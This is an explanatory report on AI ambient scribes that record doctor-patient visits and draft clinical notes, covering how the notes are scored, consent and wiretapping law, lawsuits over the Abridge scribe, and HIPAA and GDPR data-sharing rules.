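# Privacy rules and scarce patient data as barriers to AI summaries of doctor-patient conversations

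## From a recorded visit to a clinical note

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from it. Doctor and patient talk as they normally would. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, and a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) condenses the transcript into a note for the patient's record. Doctors spend a large part of the day writing notes, and human scribes, who sit in on visits and type, are expensive and scarce. But the software needs a complete recording of a private conversation. Privacy law and medical confidentiality restrict where that recording may go and who may learn from it, including engineers who would like to use it to build a better scribe.

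The software is already common in American hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from survey answers from 2,203 hospitals that 73% used ambient documentation in 2025, more than used AI for any of the other 15 purposes in the survey. Figures for individual doctors are much lower, since a hospital can answer yes when only a few of its doctors record visits. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Use is lower in Britain, where 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners who answered the August 2025 survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe and another 39% planned to start soon.

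### The steps, and the copies they leave

Maria Lopez, an invented patient, is 58 and sees her family doctor about chest pain. She describes a pressure that comes on when she lifts crates at work, and she names the packing plant and the small town where she lives. She also says she has slept badly for weeks because of her brother's addiction. The doctor examines her and orders an ECG and blood tests. The visit takes fifteen minutes.

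Before recording, the doctor asks Maria whether she agrees (what counts as agreement is in dispute), picks her appointment from the schedule and presses a button. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, describes laying her own smartphone on the desk. The app uploads the audio to a cloud service and does not keep it on the phone. Other products use a separate microphone. The one in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* runs in a web browser and sends the recording to the cloud when the consultation ends.

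Speech recognition then produces the transcript and labels who spoke. Its quality is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Error rates in clinical settings can be high. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) cites a study of home healthcare in which an Amazon product had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. OpenAI's Whisper showed no significant gap between the two groups, but its error rates were high for both, at 72% and 75%. Transcription errors can carry over into the clinical note. Gordon warns that scribes sometimes confuse "I do" with "I do not", which could be a serious mistake when a patient is being asked about chest pain.

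The language model receives the transcript and instructions about format. A common format is the SOAP note, which has four parts: Subjective (what Maria reports), Objective (what the doctor measures and finds), Assessment (the doctor's judgement) and Plan (the tests and treatment). The facts for each part are scattered through the conversation, and some are never spoken. Quiroz, Laranjo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden* that a doctor may have to say examination findings aloud for the software to capture them. If Maria's doctor hears a heart murmur and doesn't mention it, it will not appear in the draft.

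The doctor then reviews the draft. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) studied a product that let clinicians highlight a passage of the draft to see the transcript or hear the audio behind it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the clinician responsible for checking every draft before it enters the record and for removing details about other people that do not belong there. Maria's doctor might keep "poor sleep, family stress" and remove the brother's addiction. The check is needed because drafts can contain errors. Gordon had a patient with metastatic cancer who refused to believe the diagnosis, and the draft recorded that doctors had misdiagnosed him. Of the 141 scribe users in the British survey, 32% encountered errors often or always.

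Once the doctor signs the note, it moves into the electronic health record, which the hospital or practice controls. The other copies still exist at that point.

| Step | Copy of Maria's words | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Full audio: her voice, employer, town, brother's addiction | Scribe company, on cloud servers |
| Speech recognition | Word-for-word transcript with the same details | Scribe company |
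| Language model | Draft note, plus the transcript as the model's input | Scribe company, or another firm whose model it uses |
| Review | Draft with the doctor's edits | Scribe company's portal or the record system |
| Signature | Signed note | Hospital or practice |
| Afterwards | Audio and transcript until deletion; sometimes an anonymised version | Scribe company |

How long the company keeps its copies depends on the product. The clinicians in the Olson study told patients that the audio and transcript would be deleted after a short grace period. NHS England advises that an organisation can delete both once a clinician has approved the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Microsoft's stated limit for its scribe, Dragon Copilot, is 90 days for audio and transcripts and 180 days for dictation. According to *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, companies follow no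 common standard for how long they keep copies. The copies hold far more than a note would. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* raises the possibility that lawyers could request them in a malpractice case. It also raises the possibility that they contain information about relatives and friends who never consented, as with Maria's brother, who was not in the room.

### What doctors gain

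Olson and colleagues surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe from the company Abridge. They analysed the 263 people who completed both surveys. Among the 186 with usable answers on burnout, the share reporting it fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after adjustment for specialty, experience and similar factors. That is a large drop for a month, but it may overstate the scribe's effect because the study had no comparison group. People who sign up for help at a bad moment tend to feel somewhat better a month later even without it. Participants also volunteered, 40% of those who enrolled did not finish both surveys, and the answers were not anonymous. One author had an Abridge affiliation, although the two who ran the statistics took no money from the company.

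A larger study with a comparison group found a smaller effect on time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, used record-system logs to follow 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 1,809 of whom had received a scribe. Scribe users spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a reduction of about 10%. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly, whereas clinicians in the Olson study had estimated that they saved 0.9 hours a week there. The logs deserve more weight than those recollections. Only 577 of the 1,809 were known to use the scribe in at least half their visits, and that group saved more time.

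Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the few minutes saved probably cannot account for all of the reported fall in burnout. Being able to pay closer attention to patients may explain part of it. Participants in the Olson study rated their ability to give patients undivided attention at 6.5 out of 10 before the scribe and 8.6 after it, by far the largest gain among the patient-related outcomes. Gordon likewise values eye contact with patients more than the time the scribe saves.

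### How researchers score a note

A hospital has to score the draft notes to compare scribes or to judge whether a small model on its own computers is good enough. Researchers do this in roughly four ways.

ROUGE is the oldest of these measures and takes the least computing. It counts the words that a draft shares with a reference note, usually written by a clinician. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both notes in the same order. Suppose Maria's doctor writes "Patient denies chest pain at rest" and the draft reads "Patient reports chest pain at rest". Five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.83 even though the draft has the opposite meaning. A correct draft that reads "No discomfort when sitting still" would score zero.

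Concept F1 ignores the wording and compares medical content. Software picks out the medical concepts in both notes and matches them to a standard vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same thing. The score then combines two fractions:

- precision (P) = concepts in both notes ÷ concepts in the draft
- recall (R) = concepts in both notes ÷ concepts in the reference note
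- F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

If the doctor's note on Maria contains 8 concepts, the draft contains 10, and 6 appear in both, precision is 0.60, recall 0.75 and F1 0.67. Every concept counts equally, so omitting a drug allergy lowers the scores no more than omitting hay fever. The scores also depend on the software that finds the concepts. Quiroz and colleagues give the example of MetaMap, a widely used tool that, on its default settings, identified the "I" in "I am feeling fine" as a blood group antibody.

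Grading by another language model handles paraphrase better. The grader receives the transcript, the draft and a marking scheme, and returns marks for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. This is fast, but someone has to check its marks against clinicians' marks, because the grader can miss the same error that the drafting model made. If an outside company runs the grader, testing a scribe on Maria's visit also sends that company the transcript of what she said.

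The most direct way to check a draft is to count invented and omitted facts. A reviewer, ideally a clinician, marks each statement in the draft that the conversation doesn't support, then marks anything in the conversation that the draft should have included. This takes hours of expensive time and some judgement. Two reviewers may well disagree about whether a draft that leaves out Maria's brother's addiction omits a cause of her insomnia or is properly discreet. Clinicians can also rate whole notes. TechTarget describes a test in which 11 scribes and human clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings, and raters scored the notes on a standard quality questionnaire without knowing whether a scribe or a clinician had written each one.

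Published studies mix these methods. In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies, most of them on written records such as radiology reports. Ten relied on automated scores alone, and only one analysed risks to patient safety. Alabbad and Alhoshan found no standard measure for the language model's output in the 19 speech studies they reviewed. Scores from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, and a high ROUGE score by itself is weak evidence that a note is safe to sign.

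### Two barriers

Maria's recording faces two separate limits. The first applies while a model is in use, and determines whether her audio may leave the clinic, which company may receive it and how long that company may keep it. In the United States the main rules come from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which covers protected health information, meaning health information that can be linked to a person. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, conclude that a scribe company is probably a "business associate" of the hospital and so also falls under HIPAA. NHS England wants the hospital or practice to remain in control of the data, with the company acting on its instructions. In the American Medical Association's survey, patient privacy was the only area where more physicians expected AI to do harm than good,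 and 71% worried about privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for the institution's own.

The other limit is on which records anyone may use to build and test models. Writing Maria's note is part of her care, but training a future scribe on her recording is secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the care for which the clinic collected it. Permission to write the note does not automatically cover training. NHS England excludes the training of new AI products from its scribe guidance because the requirements differ, and it wants organisations to make sure that suppliers use patient data only for the individual's care. In 2019, Quiroz and colleagues reported that conversation data was scarce, partly for privacy reasons, and that the companies that had it did not share it. Researchers therefore use the data they can get, and half of the 30 studies in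 the Bednarczyk review used a single family of open intensive care datasets, which contain no conversations to summarise.

Privacy rules restrict the scribe company's copy of a visit, which is also scarce training data. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* describes the usual way to train on such data while protecting privacy: the company anonymises the data within 90 days and trains its models only on the anonymised version. US law can allow this because HIPAA does not apply to data from which a hospital has properly removed the identifying details. Gerke and Simon question how much protection this gives, since other datasets can make it fairly easy to identify the person in a record, and a voice is harder to disguise than a name.

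A clinic that erases Maria's audio when the doctor signs the note protects her against a later leak, but it destroys a real conversation paired with an approved note, the data a developer most needs. This shortage makes it harder to keep recordings in-house. A hospital that refuses to send recordings out must run its own model, and it needs recorded visits to adapt that model to its doctors and patients. If it isn't allowed to use them, a large outside company's better product becomes more tempting, and Maria's recording is more likely to be sent outside the hospital.

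## Permission to record the visit

Maria's doctor asked for her agreement before recording the visit. Whether an American doctor has to ask depends mostly on wiretapping statutes and much less on health privacy law. Legislators wrote the wiretapping statutes long before AI scribes existed, to stop people from secretly taping private conversations.

### Why complying with HIPAA is not enough

HIPAA allows a clinic to use and share protected health information without the patient's consent for treatment, payment and its own operations. Drafting a note fits within those purposes. The clinic must have a business associate agreement with the scribe company, but it can then send the company the patient's audio without asking the patient, as The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* explains. However, HIPAA is only a minimum, so a clinic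 can comply with it and still break state law.

State recording laws apply to the act of recording, whatever happens to the audio afterwards. In a one-party state, any participant in a conversation may record it without telling the others, so a doctor may record a visit without telling the patient. New York is a one-party state, where recording counts as eavesdropping only if no party has consented, according to the *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026) from CHCANYS, the state's association of community health centres. The Federal Wiretap Act also requires only one party's consent, except when someone records in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

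In an all-party state such as California, everyone in a confidential conversation must agree before anyone records it. If a patient brings her husband, the doctor needs his agreement too. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026), written for the state's doctors, sets a standard of explicit consent from everyone in the room at every visit. Spoken consent is enough if the clinic documents it.

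Lawyers and journalists disagree about how many states fall into each group. Anderson, Sinha, Cohen and Jones count 34 one-party states and 16 with all-party or mixed rules. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Dear doctor* gives 39 one-party states and 11 all-party ones, while *All About AI Scribes*, from the law firm McDermott, puts the all-party group at more than a dozen. Much of the difference comes from states that fit neither group. Oregon requires anyone recording a face-to-face conversation to inform all participants, but lets one party record a phone call. Nevada does roughly the reverse. A clinic therefore has to check the rules for in-person and remote visits separately, and in a remote visit the doctor and patient may be in different states.

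In August 2026 the urgent care journal JUCM reported that only a few states specifically require providers to disclose the use of ambient scribes. Texas and Utah have broader laws on disclosing AI, and Maine and Arizona have laws on its use in behavioural health. In much of the country, then, whether patients are told about the recording depends on hospital policy and the individual doctor.

### Three lawsuits over one company's scribe

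Since November 2025, patients have brought proposed class actions against Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and Allegheny Health Network. All three suits concern the scribe made by Abridge, whose product Olson and colleagues studied. The details below about the recordings are the patients' allegations, except where a hospital has confirmed them.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego Superior Court on 26 November 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo says he discovered the recording when he read the notes of his July appointment. The notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented, but he denies both. He says that when he complained, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him the audio could stay on the company's servers for about a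 month. His lawyers claim that Abridge's software inserted the consent statements automatically, and they estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients after it introduced the tool in April 2025.

Saucedo's suit relies on California's recording law and on the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA), which his lawyers read as requiring written authorisation before a provider shares identifiable medical information with an outside company. He wants damages, corrected records and an order that stops Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. Sharp told Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, that patient privacy was a top priority and that it could not comment on pending litigation. The court had made no findings when the two journalists wrote. If the claim about the notes is true, it is the most damaging one in the case, because a clinic would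 use a signed note to prove that it had asked for permission.

Three patients, Christina Washington, Dennis Gueretta and Rebecca Matulic, sued Sutter Health and the MemorialCare system in federal court on 8 April 2026. Their lawyers' filing, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), accuses the hospitals of having no standard script for asking, no clear notice before visits and no reliable light or sound to show that a recording was running. It makes five claims:

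- recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)
- disclosing medical information without valid authorisation, under the CMIA
- unfair competition
- intrusion on privacy
- interception of communications, under the Federal Wiretap Act

The complaint is much less specific than Saucedo's account. Its passage on the three patients' own visits omits the dates, the clinics and what the clinicians said before recording. Several statements about what Abridge does with the audio rest only on "information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to prove later. Abridge is not a defendant. A Sutter spokesperson told The HIPAA Journal that the organisation evaluates the technology carefully and uses it lawfully. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in its analysis that no court has tested the allegations on their merits.

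The five claims differ in strength. The CIPA claim requires only that someone deliberately recorded a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and an examination room is an obvious place to expect confidentiality. The federal claim is harder to win because, under the one-party rule, the doctor's consent normally makes a recording lawful. The CMIA claim also faces an obstacle, since that statute lets providers share information with firms that process medical data for them, and the hospitals will probably invoke that exception.

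Courts have ruled for both plaintiffs and defendants in related cases, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that tracks such suits. On 17 November 2025, a federal judge in San Diego refused to dismiss a CIPA claim against Invoca, whose software records calls that consumers make to its corporate client. Holland & Knight considers this one of the first notable rulings on generative AI and privacy, but the ruling only allows the claim to go forward. The defendant was also a software company, whereas the patients in California are suing the hospitals whose own staff started the recordings.

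The Allegheny suit concerns Pennsylvania, another all-party state, whose wiretapping law is the Wiretapping and Electronic Surveillance Control Act. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reported on 5 November 2026 that the plaintiffs accuse healthcare providers of violating that law by using AI. The case had just been filed, and there was no ruling. The suit followed a deal that Abridge (2025) announced in August 2025 with Highmark Health, which owns the 14-hospital Allegheny network and an insurance business. The deal covers scribes across the network, as well as prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of treatment) "at the point of conversation". A patient who agrees to be recorded to help the doctor write a note may not expect the same conversation to be used in an insurance decision.

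Plaintiffs in Pennsylvania will need to give specific details. Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026) reports that a court dismissed a WESCA claim over tracking software on a health system's website because the plaintiffs had not been specific enough. Patients with a dated note from a recorded visit should find it easier to provide such details than people who once typed symptoms into a search bar. A newer suit, against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, centers on the alleged use of recordings to improve Abridge's products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

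One court has ruled on whether patients can obtain a scribe's audio, though not on permission to record. Gail Raphael asked The Vancouver Clinic, in Washington state, for the recording of a video visit that ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. On 7 August 2026 a trial judge held that the audio served an "administrative purpose" and so fell outside the patient's right to see her health information. Henry, writing for the American Medical Association in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, calls it one of the first rulings of its kind in the country. The association had filed a brief supporting the clinic. The decision does not bind other courts. If they follow it, though, patients will be able to refuse a recording but not to obtain one, even when the audio is the best evidence of whether the doctor asked permission.

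### How damages grow with each visit

CIPA sets damages at $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual harm if that is more. Patients do not have to prove that the recording cost them anything. The Sutter plaintiffs argue that each recorded visit is a separate violation. If a court agrees, and if no patient gave valid consent, the sums look like this:

| Visits recorded without valid consent | Damages at $5,000 each |
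|---|---|
| 1 (Maria's) | $5,000 |
| 4,000 (one doctor, 20 visits a day for 200 days) | $20 million |
| 100,000 (one visit for each patient in Saucedo's estimate) | $500 million |
| 1,000,000 (250 such doctors for a year) | $5 billion |

The CMIA would add $1,000 for each patient whose information a provider negligently released, which comes to another $100 million for 100,000 patients. The federal statute allows up to $10,000 per person.

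No hospital is likely to pay the amounts at the bottom of the table, but even a fairly careful hospital is exposed. If the 250 doctors ask permission properly 98% of the time, they still miss 20,000 visits, and statutory damages of $5,000 per visit would come to $100 million. Alston & Bird point out that plaintiffs have already used statutory damages as leverage for settlements in suits over tracking software on hospital websites, and the scribe suits use the same statutes.

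Asking for consent takes a few seconds. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it obtains written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. That would be a strong defense against a CIPA claim if the staff do it. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told Sisson that consent should also be separate from the intake forms and that patients should be able to withdraw it.

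### Britain and the European Union

European data protection law puts less weight on consent and more on informing the patient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data and a further condition for health data. An NHS hospital can normally rely on its public task of providing care as the legal basis, and Article 9 permits the use of health data where care requires it. Consent is another possible basis, but Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the European Data Protection Board both warn that it is hard to treat as freely given when one side holds much more power, as a hospital does over a sick patient.

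British doctors owe patients a separate duty of confidentiality. For a patient's own care they can usually rely on implied consent, meaning the patient knows roughly what will happen and does not object. NHS England's guidance is consistent with this because it lets scribe suppliers use the data only for the individual's care. Implied consent does not cover anything that would surprise the patient. A patient might expect the doctor to keep notes, but would be unlikely to guess that a company was receiving a full recording unless told.

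The duty to inform is therefore the important safeguard. The clinic must explain who is responsible for the data, why it needs them, who receives them and how long it will keep them. Many American patients hear less. In the sentence that Abridge suggests, quoted by Sisson, the doctor mentions the recording and its benefit to the conversation and asks whether that is all right, but doesn't mention the company or how the data are stored. But a European clinic can put those details in a written privacy notice, which few patients read.

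Patients can also object. If the clinic's legal basis is its public task, Article 21 requires it to stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A clinic would struggle to show such grounds for a scribe, since the doctor can type the notes instead. Article 21 does not cover processing that an EU clinic bases on a treatment contract or a legal duty to keep records, but a sensible clinic would still switch the scribe off if a patient objected.

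Some EU countries have recording laws in addition to the GDPR. Section 201 of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence to record another person's private speech without authority, and France's criminal code likewise prohibits recording private words without the speaker's consent. A doctor in Berlin, like one in Los Angeles, should therefore ask before recording.

### How many patients agree

The best evidence on wording comes from *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025), which studied a pilot at NYU Langone Health. New York is a one-party consent state, but the hospital's policy has clinicians ask for spoken consent at the start of each visit. The researchers interviewed 18 clinicians and surveyed 103 patients who reported earlier experience with a scribe. When patients had only basic information about the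 tool, 84 (81.6%) consented. When the researchers also disclosed the AI features, the data storage and the involvement of companies, 57 (55.3%) consented, a drop of almost a third.

These were survey answers, and people may answer their own doctor differently. The patients were also unusual. They had signed up to a paid research app, their average age was 37, and more than 80% had a degree. The size of the drop could well be different in an ordinary clinic, but it is too large to be noise.

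Two other answers from the same 103 patients suggest why the extra detail mattered. Seventy-seven were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 61 did not want the scribe company to have their data. These wishes conflict when the scribe is a cloud product, because the company receives the recording. Some people who consent evidently don't know this, and consent that depends on not knowing it is weak, whatever its legal force.

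Scripts for doctors can make the misunderstanding worse. In one of the scripts Baum (2026) offers in *Patient perspective on AI scribes*, the doctor assures the patient that the tool "only records medical details we discuss". This is wrong for products like the one in Maria's visit, which record everything. Baum also cites a UC Davis Health survey in which 57% of patients preferred to hear about the scribe face to face and 45% accepted an email.

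British patients were less receptive when researchers asked them in advance. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, surveyed 55 people waiting at a hospital fracture clinic near London, 54 of whom answered the questions on scribes. Of these, 26 (48%) were likely to opt in, 13 (24%) were unlikely to, and the rest were neutral. Asked how often staff should seek permission, 24 chose every time the software is used and 12 chose every visit. These are nearly the same, so two-thirds wanted to be asked each time they came. Twelve preferred that the clinic not use the software at all, and eight of those were 60 or older. The sample is small, so these figures are rough, but a notice on the wall would fall short of what most of these patients wanted.

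An assurance about data protection was the most common choice of what would reassure them (23 people), ahead of the chance to review the notes (17) and an explanation from staff (16). A doctor's recommendation would make 19 of them more likely to agree and 6 less likely, and 29 said it would make no difference.

### Mental health visits

People are more guarded about recording when they discuss their mental health. In the New York survey, 65 of the 103 patients said a scribe would not change how they behaved at a routine physical examination, but 36 said they would hold back when discussing mental health, 42 when discussing sexual health and 53 when discussing illegal activity. Holding back a little may do no harm in an orthopaedic clinic, but in therapy the conversation is the treatment, so a patient who holds back gets worse care, and the therapist may never find out.

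The harm can also be greater if a record gets out. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the think tank Center for American Progress, says employers, family courts, immigration authorities and officials who grant security clearances may hold a psychiatric history against someone.

The article examines Kaiser Permanente, a large health system that announced its adoption of Abridge in 2024 and requires clinicians to obtain patients' consent. But several clinicians said the request does not cover where the recordings go, how long they are kept or who can access them, partly because Kaiser has not told the clinicians. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland, said that when she and colleagues asked, managers told them only that the organisation complied with the rules. She also objected that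 staff tell patients the tool will ease the doctor's burnout and free up time for the doctor's family, which makes refusing feel unkind. Clinicians feel pressure too. Marcucci-Morris, a union steward, said managers recommend Abridge to staff who face discipline over late notes.

Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, said that when she was the patient, her doctor told her about the app without asking her permission. She refused, and the doctor stopped the recording and seemed uncomfortable. Pacheco later changed doctors.

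Kaiser replied that it records nobody without their knowledge and consent, keeps recordings for no more than 14 days and does not use the data to train AI models. The Markup's article relies on a handful of critics, at least one of whom negotiates with Kaiser for the union, so it can't show how common such experiences are. But it does show a gap that Kaiser could easily close by having therapists tell patients that it deletes recordings within 14 days and doesn't train AI on them.

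Recording law gives therapy patients little protection in one-party states. The OECD's *AI Note-Taking in Therapy Breaches Patient Trust and Privacy* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes a therapist in Fayetteville, Arkansas, who recorded and transcribed sessions without clear consent. The patient felt violated and lost trust in the therapist. Arkansas is a one-party state, so the therapist's own consent would ordinarily satisfy its recording law. A signed consent form might not have helped. An expert interviewed by Michigan Public (2026) said that people scroll past these forms or feel pressured to agree, and that any recording should start with a conversation about it.

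Even a well-run consent conversation may not cover everything the software does. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, argue that psychiatric patients typically consent to an audio recording, but the software then does things that a recording does not imply. A psychiatrist's note includes a mental status examination, which describes the patient's appearance, mood, movement and thinking. Psychiatrists rarely say these observations aloud, so the scribe infers them from the words spoken. It may also propose a diagnosis. The New York patients distinguished between such uses: 63% were comfortable with a scribe that wrote routine notes, 43% with AI support for treatment plans and 30% with AI support for diagnosis.

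Roth and Ayers cite a British pilot in a child and adolescent mental health service where almost every patient accepted the scribe. That is an encouraging sign that patients are willing to be recorded, but the pilot did not check whether the notes were accurate. Roth and Ayers want hospitals to tell patients that the software also drafts observations and diagnostic impressions. Fewer patients would probably agree then, as happened in New York when explanations were longer.

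## Sending the recording to an outside company's model

If Maria agrees to the recording, it goes outside the clinic to the scribe company, which may pass it or the transcript on to a cloud host that stores the files and to the supplier of the language model that drafts the note. She has no contract with any of these companies, so her protection depends on the contracts they have signed with one another and with the clinic, and on whether they honor those contracts.

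### The chain of contracts in the United States

The audio usually goes first to the scribe company's account at a cloud host. Speech recognition runs there, so the model supplier normally receives only the transcript. Some scribe companies run their own models and don't send the transcript to a separate supplier.

The business associate agreement between the clinic and the scribe company sets out what the company may do with the patient data. It also requires the company to protect the data, report breaches and, where feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. Any subcontractor that handles the data must accept the same restrictions and becomes a business associate itself.

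| Who | What it receives | What it may do | How things can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Draft and signed note, often the audio | Use them for treatment, payment and its own operations | It signs a contract with vague limits |
| Scribe company | Audio, transcript, drafts | Produce notes and whatever else the agreement allows | It keeps visits too long or uses them for its own purposes |
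| Cloud host | Stored files, usually encrypted | Store and process them for the scribe company | An open server or a stolen password |
| Model supplier | Transcript and instructions | Return a draft | It keeps copies in its logs, or no agreement covers the account |

The clinic signs a contract only with the scribe company. HIPAA doesn't require the scribe company to ask the clinic before changing its cloud host or model supplier, so a clinic that wants to know about these changes must make notice a requirement in the contract.

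The first contract, between the clinic and the scribe vendor, can be missing or inadequate. In Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, the law firm reports seeing scribe deals with no valid agreement, and others with disclaimers that left the vendor almost no liability. Some agreements allowed uses that HIPAA forbids, such as training models on patient data without authorisation. The firm gives no counts, so it is unclear how common these faults are. It advises clinics to make the agreement state which data the company handles, how it may use them and whether it keeps them afterwards.

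A vendor's missing contract with a subcontractor can also lead to a penalty. In 2023 the federal Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, announced a $350,000 settlement with MedEvolve, a company that makes software for medical practices. MedEvolve had left a server with data on 230,572 people open to the internet, and the regulator also found that it had no business associate agreement with one of its subcontractors. The practices that hired MedEvolve probably could not have discovered either fault by reading their own contracts.

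HIPAA also has a minimum necessary standard, under which clinics and business associates should use and share no more information than the task needs. It doesn't apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment, but a scribe company isn't a provider, so the standard probably covers what it receives. An ambient scribe is hard to reconcile with this standard because it must record the whole conversation before anyone knows which parts matter, so the company receives what was said about the brother's addiction as well as the chest pain. The clinic has more control over other access, such as whether the software may open Maria's full chart and which of the company's employees may play the recording.

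The returned draft can also end up in the wrong patient's chart. Foley & Lardner warn that this could count as a breach under HIPAA and state law, even if no outsider sees the information.

### Security rules that are still waiting

HIPAA's Security Rule requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards for electronic health information and leaves organisations a good deal of choice. Encryption, for example, is "addressable", which means an organisation may use an alternative if it documents why encryption would not be reasonable in its case.

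In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, it would end the distinction between required and addressable measures and make multi-factor authentication mandatory. The most useful change for scribes concerns oversight of suppliers. Clinics would need written verification of certain safeguards from their business associates at least once every 12 months, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*.

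HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but has since moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action. In *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish the rule, whereas Clark Hill thinks HHS may be considering a narrower version. More than 100 healthcare organisations have lobbied against the proposal. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic record systems, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the draft would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming who sets them. Until HHS decides, a hospital that wants yearly proof of its scribe company's security has to negotiate for it.

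### Controllers, processors and transfers abroad

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. To remain the controller of scribe data, as NHS England wants, a hospital or practice has to give the supplier clear, documented instructions on storage and deletion. A supplier that makes a significant part of these decisions itself may become a joint controller, with its own legal responsibility to patients. A processor also needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor, so a British or European hospital should hear about a new model supplier in time to object.

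Health data are a "special category" under the GDPR, and the Article 9 exception for care doesn't stretch to a supplier's own product development.

Before it switches the scribe on, the hospital normally has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to patients and the measures against them. NHS England, which published a template in March 2026, considers an assessment highly likely to be a legal requirement because scribes process health data on a large scale and the public doesn't yet understand the technology well. The assessment is most useful when it covers every company in the chain, because one that describes only the scribe company leaves out the two businesses the hospital knows least about.

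Sending data abroad requires a further legal ground, such as an official decision that the other country protects personal data adequately, or standard contract clauses backed by an assessment of that country's laws. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for transfers to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, so a hospital with an American supplier should have a plan in case the current arrangement is struck down too. Remote access can also count as a transfer, for example when a support engineer at an American subcontractor opens a file on a London server. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask where a product's data are accessed from, shared and stored. A supplier's promise of "UK data centres" covers only where the data are stored.

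### NHS England and the non-compliant scribes

British clinicians started using scribes before their employers had done these checks. In a warning sent on 9 June 2025, NHS England told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. NHS England also said that the local trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant tool. Tech Monitor, citing a Sky News investigation, reported that several such tools were still in widespread clinical use and that suppliers without basic governance approval were approaching NHS organisations directly.

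Essex LMC, a committee that represents local GPs, says in *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026) that practices must complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection impact assessment before they start, and must use a product that meets NHS standards. The committee warns about missing checks because without them a practice could not know where its recordings had gone. The warning is not evidence that a tool has leaked anything.

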